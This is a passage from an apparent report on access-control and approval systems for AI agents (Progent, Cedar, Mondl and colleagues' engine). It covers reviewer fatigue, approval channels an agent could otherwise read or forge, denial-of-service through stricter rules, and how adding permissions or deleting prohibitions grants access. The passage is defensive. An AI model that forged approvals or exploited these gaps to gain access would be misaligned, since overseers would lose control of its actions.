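The 1.0% figure is not evidence that the solver's check works, because the system approved every expansion that the solver flagged. The 0% figure depends on a reviewer who rejects malicious recipients and never grants unrestricted access to sensitive tools. Real reviewers may tire of approval requests. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) treats that fatigue as a security weakness and recommends that each request show its consequence and a less intrusive alternative. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) also recommends sending approvals over a channel that the agent can't read or forge.

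Progent applies stricter rules without approval, so an outsider could still stop the agent from working, as in the attack on SED. A company can guard against this by also running the comparison in reverse and reviewing the calls that an update would newly refuse.

**Denying by default.** Cedar and Progent refuse any action that no rule permits, and Mondl and colleagues' system also blocks actions if the policy engine fails. Deleting a permission or crashing the checker therefore only causes refusals. To gain access, an outsider or a self-serving author has to get a permission added, or get a prohibition deleted when a broader permission covers the same action.
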